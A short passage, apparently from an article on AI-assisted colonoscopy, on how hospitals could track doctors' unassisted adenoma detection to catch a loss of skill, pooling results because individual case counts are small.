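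Customers would have to test for themselves how well their staff work without the AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* already covers how doctors should maintain their competence. A hospital could have its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI each month and track how many adenomas they find. It would need to combine results across doctors or over a long period, because the Polish doctors averaged only 34 unassisted colonoscopies each after the software arrived, too few to distinguish one doctor's decline from chance.
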